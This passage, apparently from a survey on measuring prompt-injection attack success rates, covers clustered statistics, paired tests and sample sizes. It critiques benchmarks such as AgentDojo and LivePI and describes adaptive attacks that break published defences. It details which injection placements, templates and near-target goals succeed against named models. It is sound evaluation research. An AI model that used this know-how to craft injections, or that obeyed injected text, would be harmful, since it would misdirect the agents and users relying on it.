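Survey statisticians faced the same problem when they interviewed several people from each village instead of picking individuals from the whole country. They measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if attempts in the same scenario are no more alike than attempts in different ones, and 1 if the scenario completely determines the outcome. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

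Suppose ρ is 0.3. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so 8,000 attempts are equivalent to about 132 independent ones. The table shows that more attempts at each scenario add little after the first few.

| Attempts at each of 40 scenarios | Total attempts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 127 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 132 |
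| 400 | 16,000 | 133 |

The effective number of independent observations cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, here 40/0.3 = 133. Doubling the attempts on the same 40 scenarios from 8,000 to 16,000 adds less than one independent observation, whereas ten more scenarios with 200 attempts each would add 33.

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Anthropic hasn't published the number of successes in each scenario, which is needed to calculate ρ, but its totals limit the possible values. In the coding test, the 45 successes against Opus 5 fell in 13 scenarios. If they were spread as evenly as possible, ρ would be about 0.01. If 33 were in one scenario and one in each of the others, it would be about 0.12. The 8,000 attempts were therefore equivalent to between 330 and 3,200 independent ones. In the browser test without safeguards, ρ must have been at least 0.35, so the 1,290 attempts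 were equivalent to at most about 300 independent ones.

This also allows a fairer test of the difference between the 0.56% and 0.31% attack success rates. Even if the successes against both models were spread as evenly as possible over the scenarios where any attack succeeded, accounting for the clustering raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.14.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests how well the formula works on real results. One of its benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, turns each school maths problem into a template and generates many variants by changing details such as names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, scores typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from draw to draw. With ten variants from each of ten templates, scores varied by 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score only about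 half the time. The estimated ρ was 0.74, compared with 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs from 12 software projects.

The simple formula underestimated the extra spread on the maths problems by 13% to 21%. Qiu's baseline draws took a large share of the available templates, which made them unusually similar to each other, and the formula doesn't allow for this. With a correction, the predictions were typically within a few per cent.

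Testers can't assume that one model's ρ applies to another. Among the systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. But the results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one, so developers could help others plan tests of new models by publishing scenario-by-scenario results for their old ones.

### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

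Both models faced the same 40 scenarios, some of which are probably harder to defend than others whichever model is in them. A paired test takes account of this, while Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated scenarios.

McNemar's test uses only the scenarios in which the attack succeeded against exactly one of the two models. Let b be the number in which it succeeded against only the first model and c the number in which it succeeded against only the second. If the models are equally resistant, each of these scenarios is equally likely to count toward b or c, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did.

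For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, b must exceed c by six, but readers can't tell from the published totals how many scenarios the two models had in common.

| Sonnet 5's seven broken scenarios | Only Opus 5 fell | Only Sonnet 5 fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven also broken for Opus 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Six also broken for Opus 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| None also broken for Opus 5 | 13 | 7 | 0.26 |

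So the difference is significant only if attackers broke Opus 5 in every scenario where they broke Sonnet 5. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing 80 yes-or-no results.

A non-significant result wouldn't show that the models are equally resistant, either. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference in scenario-level ASR that runs from 4 points in favour of Opus 5 to 33 points in favour of Sonnet 5.

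*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents an automated attacker called AutoInject. The paper's appendix gives a Wilson interval for almost every success rate and uses paired McNemar tests to compare AutoInject with the best competing attack. The paper compares attacks on one model, but the method is the same for comparing models under one attack.

One of their targets was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 scenarios and the best hand-written template in 1 of 32. The Wilson intervals (11.0% to 38.8% and 0.6% to 15.7%) overlap, and Fisher's test gives a p-value just above 0.05, but McNemar's test gives one below 0.05. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that a difference is due to chance, particularly when the data are paired. The other five templates never succeeded,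 but their intervals reach 10.7%, so 32 scenarios are too few to rule out a success rate of one in ten.

The larger experiments by Chen and colleagues cover 949 scenarios, which combine 97 user tasks with various attacker goals. Scenarios that share a user task probably give similar results. The appendix doesn't address this, so its intervals are probably too narrow. For example, AutoInject's rate of 58.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash has an interval of 54.8% to 61.1%. AutoInject could use up to 260 queries per scenario, while each template was a single ready-made text. The tests show that AutoInject's lead isn't due to chance, but some of it may come from the extra tries.

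McNemar's test reduces each scenario to a yes or a no. To compare success rates instead, testers can subtract one model's rate from the other's in each scenario and treat those differences as the data. If the two models' standard errors (the typical size of the error in each estimate) are SE_A and SE_B, and their scenario results have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

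With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of scenarios. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the figures in it give a half. The correction lowers his estimate of the questions needed to detect a three-point difference from 969 to about 730.)

### From one attempt to fifteen

The first section found ASR@3 by counting how many ways of picking three attempts out of five include a success. In general, if c of the n attempts in a scenario succeeded, the estimate is

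$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the scenarios. Researchers who test code-writing models call the same quantity pass@k when "success" means a correct program. The formula needs at least k attempts per scenario. It is also unbiased, as long as attempts within a scenario are independent of each other.

A common shortcut estimates ASR@k as 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, where p is the measured success rate. For a single scenario, this estimate is too low on average. With one success in five attempts, it puts ASR@3 at 49%, while the formula above gives 60%. When p is an average over many scenarios, the estimate is usually too high, and by much more.

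On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic measured a 3.1% success rate for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. The shortcut predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, within 15 attempts, but the reported rate was 20.0%.

Differences between scenarios can explain the gap. If each attempt succeeded 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the others, a single attempt in a random scenario would succeed 3.1% of the time. Fifteen attempts would break a vulnerable scenario about 90% of the time and would never break the others, so the overall rate would be 19.7%, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but any variation between scenarios makes the result lower than the shortcut's prediction.

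Two attacks with the same average success rate can therefore break very different shares of scenarios after several tries. Against GPT-5, the universal attacks of Hofer and colleagues succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, and the attacks tailored to one scenario succeeded in 4.5%. But the universal attacks broke 30% of scenarios at least once, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. The 30% can be more than four times the 4.7% success rate because each of the four "attempts" mentioned in the first section was a whole search run, followed by six tries of the resulting attack.

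Uncertainty is harder to calculate for ASR@k than for a single attempt. Qiu used ρ to widen the usual intervals and got close to the intended 95% coverage for single-attempt scores. For pass@16, the same correction reached only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. No one has shown that the standard corrections work for the rate of success within 15 attempts. A developer that reports this rate should at least publish the scenario-level results behind it.

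### Bootstraps and regression models

The cluster bootstrap is a way to calculate intervals without a formula. If there are 40 scenarios, the computer draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a scenario is drawn, all its attempts against both models are included. The computer calculates the difference in ASR and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual attempts instead of whole scenarios would repeat the mistake of treating attempts from the same scenario as independent.

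The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of scenarios. In Qiu's maths experiments, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With bug-fixing tasks from only two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, so about 35% of bootstrap samples would omit that scenario and give an ASR of zero. If no attack succeeds in any scenario, every sample gives zero, and the bootstrap fails as the textbook formula does, by producing an interval of zero width.

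A mixed-effects logistic model is a regression that estimates all the layers of variation together. For an attempt on model a in scenario s, using an attack from search run r, it might take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \beta_a + u_s + v_{as} + w_r.$$

The testers want to compare the values of β, which describe how easy each model is to attack. In the regression, u is the difficulty of the scenario, v accounts for a model doing unusually well or badly in a particular scenario, and w is the luck of the search. The regression assumes that u, v and w are random draws from bell curves and estimates how wide those curves are.

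Leaving out v, as people often do, assumes that the gap between two models is the same in every scenario, apart from noise. If the gap does vary between scenarios, the resulting intervals are too narrow. The regression can also use incomplete data, for example when some runs crashed or one model faced a few extra scenarios.

It works poorly when attacks rarely succeed. If no attack succeeds against a model, the best-fitting β is minus infinity, and if attacks succeed in only one scenario, there is too little data to estimate u or v well. A Bayesian version keeps the estimates finite by starting from an assumption about which values are plausible. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for small clustered tests because, in their simulations, intervals based on the normal approximation had the wrong coverage even after a correction for clustering. But with so few successes, the starting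 assumption strongly affects the estimates, so testers should report how the estimates change under different assumptions.

### More than two models

The public competition had 13 models, which make 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally resistant and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about four pairs would appear to differ.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/78, or about 0.0006. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With very many pairs, testers may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings.

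The results can then provide a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly more resistant. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less resistant. The table shows these ranges for the four models in Anthropic's coding test, with extended thinking and no safeguards, using Fisher's test and Holm's method on the six pairs.

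| Model | Scenarios broken, out of 40 | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Mythos 5 | 8 | 1 to 3 |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 1 to 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 23 | 3 to 4 |

The scenario counts show only that Opus 4.8 is clearly worse than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. The comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 has a p-value of about 0.04, which would be significant on its own but is not after the correction. Paired tests might well show a difference between these two models, and so might a comparison of the attack success rates per attempt, which were 0.56% for Opus 5 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8.

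Another option is to rank the models in every bootstrap sample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This is easy, but the ranges can be too narrow when several models are nearly tied.

### Sample sizes

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level. To tell a true rate of p₁ from one of p₂, each model then needs about

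$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent observations. The last two columns of the table convert this into scenarios for a ρ of 0.3.

| True rates | Independent observations per model | Scenarios, with 10 attempts at each | Scenarios, with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% | 45 | 17 | 14 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 420 | 340 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 850 | 690 |

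In each of the last two rows, one model is twice as easy to attack as the other, but halving both rates doubles the data needed. As models become more resistant, tests therefore need more data to detect the same relative differences. The first row slightly understates the data needed, because at a 2% success rate a sample of 45 would usually contain at most one success, and Fisher's test would need closer to 57 observations.

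A lower ρ greatly reduces the data needed. At a ρ of 0.05, distinguishing a 2% attack success rate from a 4% one could take as few as 57 scenarios, given enough attempts at each. Pairing reduces the data needed further when the models tend to fail in the same places. A Bonferroni correction for comparing 78 pairs of models multiplies it by about 2.3.

To detect a difference between attack success rates of 0.31% and 0.56%, Anthropic would have needed about 10,900 independent attempts on each model, but it had 8,000 clustered ones. The comparison by scenario was also too small. With 40 scenarios, if attackers could break 17.5% for one model, they would have to be able to break about 45% for the other for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

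On the 28-scenario Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that is much easier to detect. If attacks in each scenario either always succeeded within 15 attempts or never did, an unpaired test would have about a 61% chance of detecting a gap that large. The true chance is probably higher, because attacks in many scenarios succeed only some of the time and both models faced the same scenarios.

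The sample size needed depends on which models are being compared. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to separate each pair of 11 fuzzers on 20 programs. The usual 20 runs were enough in 55% of cases. In another 15%, even the hundred or more runs available were too few, and some of the closest pairs would have needed thousands. The same problem arises when two models are nearly tied, and reporting a tie is usually more sensible than running enough scenarios to separate them.

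## Benchmarks that replay fixed attacks

The easiest way to compare models is to write a set of scenarios and attacks once and replay them unchanged against every model. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind for agents, and most of the studies in this section use or extend it.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo simulates four settings, called suites: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack, Banking and Travel. Each suite has user tasks and attacker goals, called injection tasks. In Banking, for example, one user task is to pay a bill saved in a file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker.

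1. The software sets up a bank with made-up accounts, transactions and files. Placeholders mark the places where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the text of the bill.
2. An attack template turns the attacker's goal into a message, which fills the placeholders. The standard template presents the goal as an important request that the agent must deal with before the original task.
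3. The agent receives the user's request, calls tools and reads the results, including the planted message.
4. When the agent stops, one function checks whether it paid the bill and another checks whether the attacker got the money. Both inspect the simulated bank, so no language model has to judge the outcome.
5. The software repeats this for every pairing of a user task with an injection task in the suite. The ASR is the share of pairings in which the attacker's goal was met.

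AgentDojo also measures utility by running the user tasks without an attack. Hofer and colleagues explain that it can give the agent an injection task as if the user had asked for it, which shows whether the agent can do the attacker's task.

The first version had 629 pairings and the current one has 949. According to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, 560 of the current pairings are in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack. Comparing these numbers with the original ones shows that all 320 new pairings are in Workspace, where eight new attacker goals are each paired with the same 40 user tasks. The benchmark still has only 97 user tasks.

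A fixed template can also suit one model better than another. The standard template addresses the model and the user by name. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, 47.7% of attacks succeeded with both names correct, 45.8% with neutral wording, but only 23.7% when the message called the model Claude. Replaying the template against several models without changing the name will therefore make most of them look more resistant than they are.

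### Scores close to zero

AgentDojo no longer separates most leading models. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three of AgentDojo's attacker goals, stated plainly without the template, at every point where the agent read planted text. The published percentages suggest about 130 to 137 such points per model. At least one of the three attacks worked at 1.5% to 5.9% of these points, depending on the model. Five of the seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had only two or three failures each. The 95% confidence interval for two failures at 135 points is 0.4% to 5.2%, so these results can't show which of those five models is more resistant.

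InjecAgent, also from 2024, is a simpler benchmark that gives the model one prepared tool result containing an attack and records what the model does next. Because the model never has to complete a task, InjecAgent can't measure utility. It is also close to saturated for defended models. Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 61% for an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but 1% or less with each of three defences. On AgentDojo, the same three defences reduced the ASR from 28% to zero.

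Even a simple filter can do this. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a second language model remove suspicious instructions from tool results before GPT-4o saw them. The ASR on AgentDojo fell from 57.7% to zero. They concluded that the benchmarks' attacks were too weak. That seems right, since many of the same defences failed on Liu and colleagues' longer documents.

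One response is to write harder scenarios. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 user tasks in which the agent must change its plan along the way and follow some helpful instructions from outside sources. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn.

But AgentDyn reuses AgentDojo's standard template, and Li and colleagues themselves call its attacks relatively weak against the latest models, which have probably trained on that template. When Gong and colleagues tried AgentDyn's attacker goals, again without the template, six of their seven models had an ASR of 2.1% or less within three attempts. AgentDyn's harder user tasks better test whether a defence interferes with legitimate work, but they don't make the attacks stronger.

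### The same message in a different place

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether models rank the same when the attack stays the same and only its location changes. They gave 13 models AgentDojo tasks along with an attacker-controlled tool. They put the same attack message either at the end of the tool's output or at the end of its description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool does. The table shows the average ASR over the four suites for six of the models.

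| Model | Message in tool output | Message in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash was the second most resistant of the 13 models in the first condition and the least resistant in the second. GPT-4.1 went from second worst to third best. Overall, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order, with a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 33.3% to 57.7% for the same figure, apparently from a different way of resampling.)

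The baseline for that 44.9% is 50%, because two unrelated orderings would, on average, disagree on half of all pairs. With 13 models, unrelated orderings would usually reverse between 23 and 55 pairs, so 35 reversals is within the range expected by chance. These models' ranking on tool outputs was almost no help in predicting their ranking on tool descriptions.

Some of the reversals mean little, though, because the models were practically tied. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 changed places, but their rates on tool outputs were 53.3% and 54.9%. The published results are detailed enough to check all 35 reversed pairs. If every attempt counts as independent, 21 pairs differ significantly in both conditions, and 11 of those involve Gemini-3-Flash. The other 14 reversals could be partly noise.

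Even 21 may be too many, because attempts that share a user task aren't independent. Eight of the models had only 175 attempts per condition, split 45, 25, 35 and 70 across the suites. Those numbers are five times the number of attacker goals in each suite, which suggests that these models faced just 20 different user tasks. The other five models had 403 attempts each, so many of the comparisons are also between models that faced different cases.

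The experiment has other limits. Sakib and colleagues ran all the models at temperature zero and used a single attack message, changing only the attacker's goal. When they varied the message on some models that were vulnerable through tool descriptions, the ASR ranged from 21.7% for the bare instruction to 58.3% for a version with one persuasive element removed, compared with 42.2% for the full message. Another message might therefore have produced different reversals. Exposure may also differ between the conditions, since a model sees every tool description before it acts but sees a tool's output only if it calls the tool.

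They also ran the experiment outside AgentDojo, with four models, four simple scenarios and five repetitions. Gemini-3-Flash was again far more vulnerable through descriptions (an ASR of 100% against 0%), and GPT-4.1 through outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much more vulnerable through outputs on AgentDojo, had an ASR of 75% through descriptions and 25% through outputs. Four scenarios are very few, but this reversal is a reason to doubt that a model is consistently more vulnerable through the same channel.

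The study shows that the location of an attack can change the result by tens of percentage points for some models, including recent ones. I would not read it as showing that 45% of published rankings are wrong. A company that writes all its own tools can mostly ignore attacks in tool descriptions, but one that lets its agents use tools from strangers needs results for both locations.

### Goals close to the user's task

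Most fixed attacks try to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request. For example, if the user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment of 50, a typical AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent change the user's password. Gong and colleagues tested attacks with goals much closer to the task, such as making the payment 51 or scheduling it a day late. They call these near-target attacks and divide them into those that make the result incorrect and those that make it harmful.

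Their larger experiment used ten datasets of language tasks, such as answering a question about a document or summarising it. They tested each model on 1,399 samples, with three attacks of each type per sample, and used the same attacks for every model. The table shows how often at least one of the three succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
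| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Five of the seven models looked almost immune to attacks with an unrelated goal, but attacks aimed at causing a wrong answer succeeded against four of those five at least 19% of the time. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because for every model, one attempt at causing a wrong answer succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal.

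Several of the gaps between models are too small to support a ranking. Adding up the results for each dataset gives the number of samples behind each percentage, and the Wilson intervals for the closest pairs are:

| Attack type | Models | Samples broken | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated goal | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 and 6 | 0.1–0.7% and 0.2–0.9% |
| Incorrect result | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 | 499 and 506 | 33.2–38.2% and 33.7–38.7% |
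| Harmful result | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58 and 60 | 3.2–5.3% and 3.3–5.5% |

Gong and colleagues note that Opus 5 has the lowest observed rate of harmful results, but its lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash is two samples out of 1,399.

The reversal between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is much more convincing. When the attacks had unrelated goals, they succeeded on 6 samples against Sol and 34 against Opus 5, and Sol did at least as well as Opus 5 in all ten datasets. When the goal was to produce incorrect results, attacks succeeded on 33.0% of samples against Sol and 19.2% against Opus 5, and Opus 5 did better in nine of the ten datasets. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. A buyer who looked only at the conventional attacks, which have unrelated goals, would have picked Sol, even though it is easier to trick into giving wrong answers.

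It's less clear that closeness to the task makes these attacks work. A language model wrote each near-target attack for a particular task, given a correct answer, while the unrelated attacks were drawn at random from a general pool. This tailoring could account for some of the advantage. Also, not every target was a violation. When three experts checked a sample of the language-task targets, they agreed that 91.3% of the "incorrect" ones were incorrect and 86.7% of the "harmful" ones were harmful. Neither problem comes close to explaining a rise from 0.4% to 33.0%.

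The same pattern appeared with agents. On AgentDojo, the ASR for incorrect results within three attempts ranged from 7.5% for Opus 5 to 32.4% for Sol. On AgentDyn, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were at 16.5% and 16.8%, but each had only about 100 cases, so both intervals run from roughly 10% to 25%. The agent results are also harder to compare with the conventional attacks because the success checks differed. A near-target attack usually counted as successful as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, whereas a conventional attack had to change the simulated environment in the intended way.

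### Other things that move the score

**The success check.** Agent Security Bench, another fixed benchmark, counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of these tools do nothing harmful, which is why the attack success rate stayed at 16.3% even with their filter on. Checks can also miss successful attacks. Sakib and colleagues had to correct three of AgentDojo's Banking checks, which had missed attacks that succeeded by an unexpected route.

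**Sometimes a model does what the attacker wants even without an attack.** In one part of LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of long documents, the attacker wants the model to approve a code change. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes both with no attack and with a simple injected instruction. Its ASR for that attack was therefore 27%, although the attack seems to have had no effect.

This can reverse a comparison. With an attack that pretends the original task is already finished, the ASR in code review was 34% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for Llama-3.1-8B, so GPT-4.1 looks slightly worse. Without an attack, the rates were 27% and 13%, so the attack added 7 points for GPT-4.1 and 16 for Llama. With 100 documents per test, none of these differences is precise. The baseline matters less for stronger attacks. GPT-5.6 averaged 8% without an attack and 61% under the strongest hand-written attack.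 Gong and colleagues handled the problem well by not counting any violation that also occurred in a run without the attack.

**The harness.** Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so they added an instruction to complete every task without asking. This keeps the test running, but asking before an unexpected payment is a good defence, so the instruction probably raises the ASR most for models that would otherwise have asked. In *SecOPD*, the final versions of the newly trained models had a context limit of 32,768 tokens on AgentDojo, while the undefended model and MetaSecAlign had 16,384. An agent that runs out of context may fail at both the user's task and the attacker's.

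Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek and set it to low for Opus 5, Gemini, GLM and Kimi. They didn't measure the effect of these settings, so the reversal between Sol and Opus 5 strictly applies only to Sol without reasoning and Opus 5 with low reasoning. In Anthropic's computer-use test, there were about 15 successes against Opus 5 with extended thinking and 11 without, which is too small a difference to tell whether thinking helps.

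How a benchmark averages its suites can change which model has the higher ASR, even when the attempts are the same. Sakib and colleagues gave each suite equal weight and found a higher ASR on tool outputs for Qwen3-32B (45.4%) than for GPT-OSS-20B (42.4%). If the suites instead count in proportion to their cases in the current AgentDojo, Workspace makes up 59% of the score, and the figures become about 25% for Qwen3-32B and 32% for GPT-OSS-20B. Differences in averaging may also partly explain why Debenedetti and colleagues reported 47.7% for GPT-4o and Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported 57.7% with the same template.

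### Small samples inside a large total

*LivePI* is more realistic than AgentDojo in one respect, because its agent runs on a real machine with working email, chat and web access. It tests each of five models once on each of 169 cases. The cases are spread over several channels, and some channels have very few.

| Channel | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
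| Group chat | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Email | 50 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Local documents | 50 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| Code repositories | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 169 | 18 (10.7%) | 28 (16.6%) | 46 (27.2%) |

With four repository cases, two successes give an interval of 15% to 85%, and four successes give 51% to 100%. The paper rightly treats these results as a warning sign, not an estimate. In email, one success in 50 gives an interval of 0.4% to 10.5%, and three give 2.1% to 16.2%, so the email results can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from Kimi K2.5. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 50 cases are combinations of just ten attack templates and five goals.

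The results in the group-chat row are an effect of the harness, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model in the same role as the user's messages. Those 15 cases account for most of the 18 successes against Opus 4.6 and make it harder to compare with the other models. Over all 169 cases, the difference between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 has a p-value of about 0.15. Without the group chats, attacks succeeded in 3 of 154 cases against Opus 4.6 and 13 of 154 against Kimi K2.5, and the p-value is about 0.02.

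*LivePI* does support a few comparisons. In local documents, 25 of the 50 attacks succeeded against GLM-5, one of the two models not in the table, and none succeeded against Opus 4.6, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But the three highest totals, 46 successful attacks against GPT-5.3-Codex, 47 against GLM-5 and 50 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, are too close to rank those models. GPT-5.3, a close relative of GPT-5.3-Codex, judged all the results, although the testers also checked for concrete effects such as sent emails.

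### What a replayed attack can establish

A high ASR on a fixed benchmark is strong evidence that a model is vulnerable. The attacks are public and need no skill to reuse, so if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash follows an unrelated instruction in 15.5% of documents within three attempts, real attackers can expect a similar rate on similar documents. Fixed attacks are also good for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, because the test is identical each time.

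A low ASR is much weaker evidence than a high one. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that Sakib and colleagues placed in tool outputs. Even if the attempts were independent, that would only put its true ASR for such attacks below about 0.7%. The same message in a tool description succeeded between 18% and 41% of the time, depending on the suite. The first result was valid, but it applied only to that message in tool outputs.

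Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this in 2024, writing that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. They meant AgentDojo to be a framework to which researchers would keep adding new attacks, including adaptive ones. Used as a fixed list, it can help a buyer rule out the weakest models, but not choose between two that both score close to zero.

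## Experiments with attackers that adapt to each model

In a fixed benchmark, an attack that fails gets no second version. An adaptive attacker looks at what the agent did, rewrites the attack and tries again. The tools differ a good deal, but the loop is nearly always the same:

1. The attacker proposes one or more injections, usually variations on an existing one.
2. The testers plant each injection, run the agent and pass back some feedback. This may be a bare yes or no, or it may include the agent's reply, its tool calls and a score for how close the attack came.
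3. The attacker revises the injections that came closest.
4. The search stops when an attack succeeds or the attempt budget runs out.

The attacker may be a person, a language model prompted to write attacks, a model trained to write them, or an algorithm that uses the target's weights to choose each word.

### What the attacker practised on

The fairest way to prepare the attacks is to run a new search against each model in the ranking, so that each faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. The comparison can still be biased, because an attacker may be better at breaking one company's models than another's. A search that stops at its first success also counts a single lucky success the same as a reliable attack, which puts models whose behaviour varies a lot from run to run at a disadvantage.

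Developing attacks on an older or smaller model and replaying them on the new ones takes less effort than adapting them to each model. Transferred attacks usually make a model look more resistant than it is, though less so if it resembles the model they were developed on. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. A ranking based on those attacks would put GPT-5 well ahead of the small models, partly because nobody had looked for GPT-5's weaknesses. If the older model comes from one of the companies in the ranking, the bias could favour that company's new model or count against it. The new model may have inherited the weaknesses that the attacks exploit, or its developers may have fixed those in particular.

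An attacker can also practise on the test scenarios and learn the exact user task, file names and tools. This raises the ASR above what the same attacker would achieve in unfamiliar scenarios. The increase is largest for models whose weaknesses depend on such details, so a model can rank lower because of failures that wouldn't happen elsewhere. The results are still valid for an attacker who knows the victim's task, but testers who want to make claims about new scenarios have to keep some scenarios out of the attacker's practice. A test can adapt to both the model and the scenario if it runs a fresh search against each model and tunes every attack to the scenario used for scoring.

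*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test with held-out tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had ranked among the most resistant on AgentDojo under fixed attacks. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks, then tried them on the other Workspace tasks. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the Banking, Slack and Travel suites, so they didn't depend much on details of the tasks the red-teamers had seen. The test shows that the model's score under fixed attacks was a poor guide to its resistance, but it doesn't show how the model would have compared with others, because CAISI adapted its attacks to only one model.

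CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks without adapting them. When it tried each attack 25 times across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rate stayed well below 100% because some attacks rarely or never worked.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. For each defence, the researchers picked whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to work. The table shows the results for the ten prompt injection defences.

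| Defence | How it works | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
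| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
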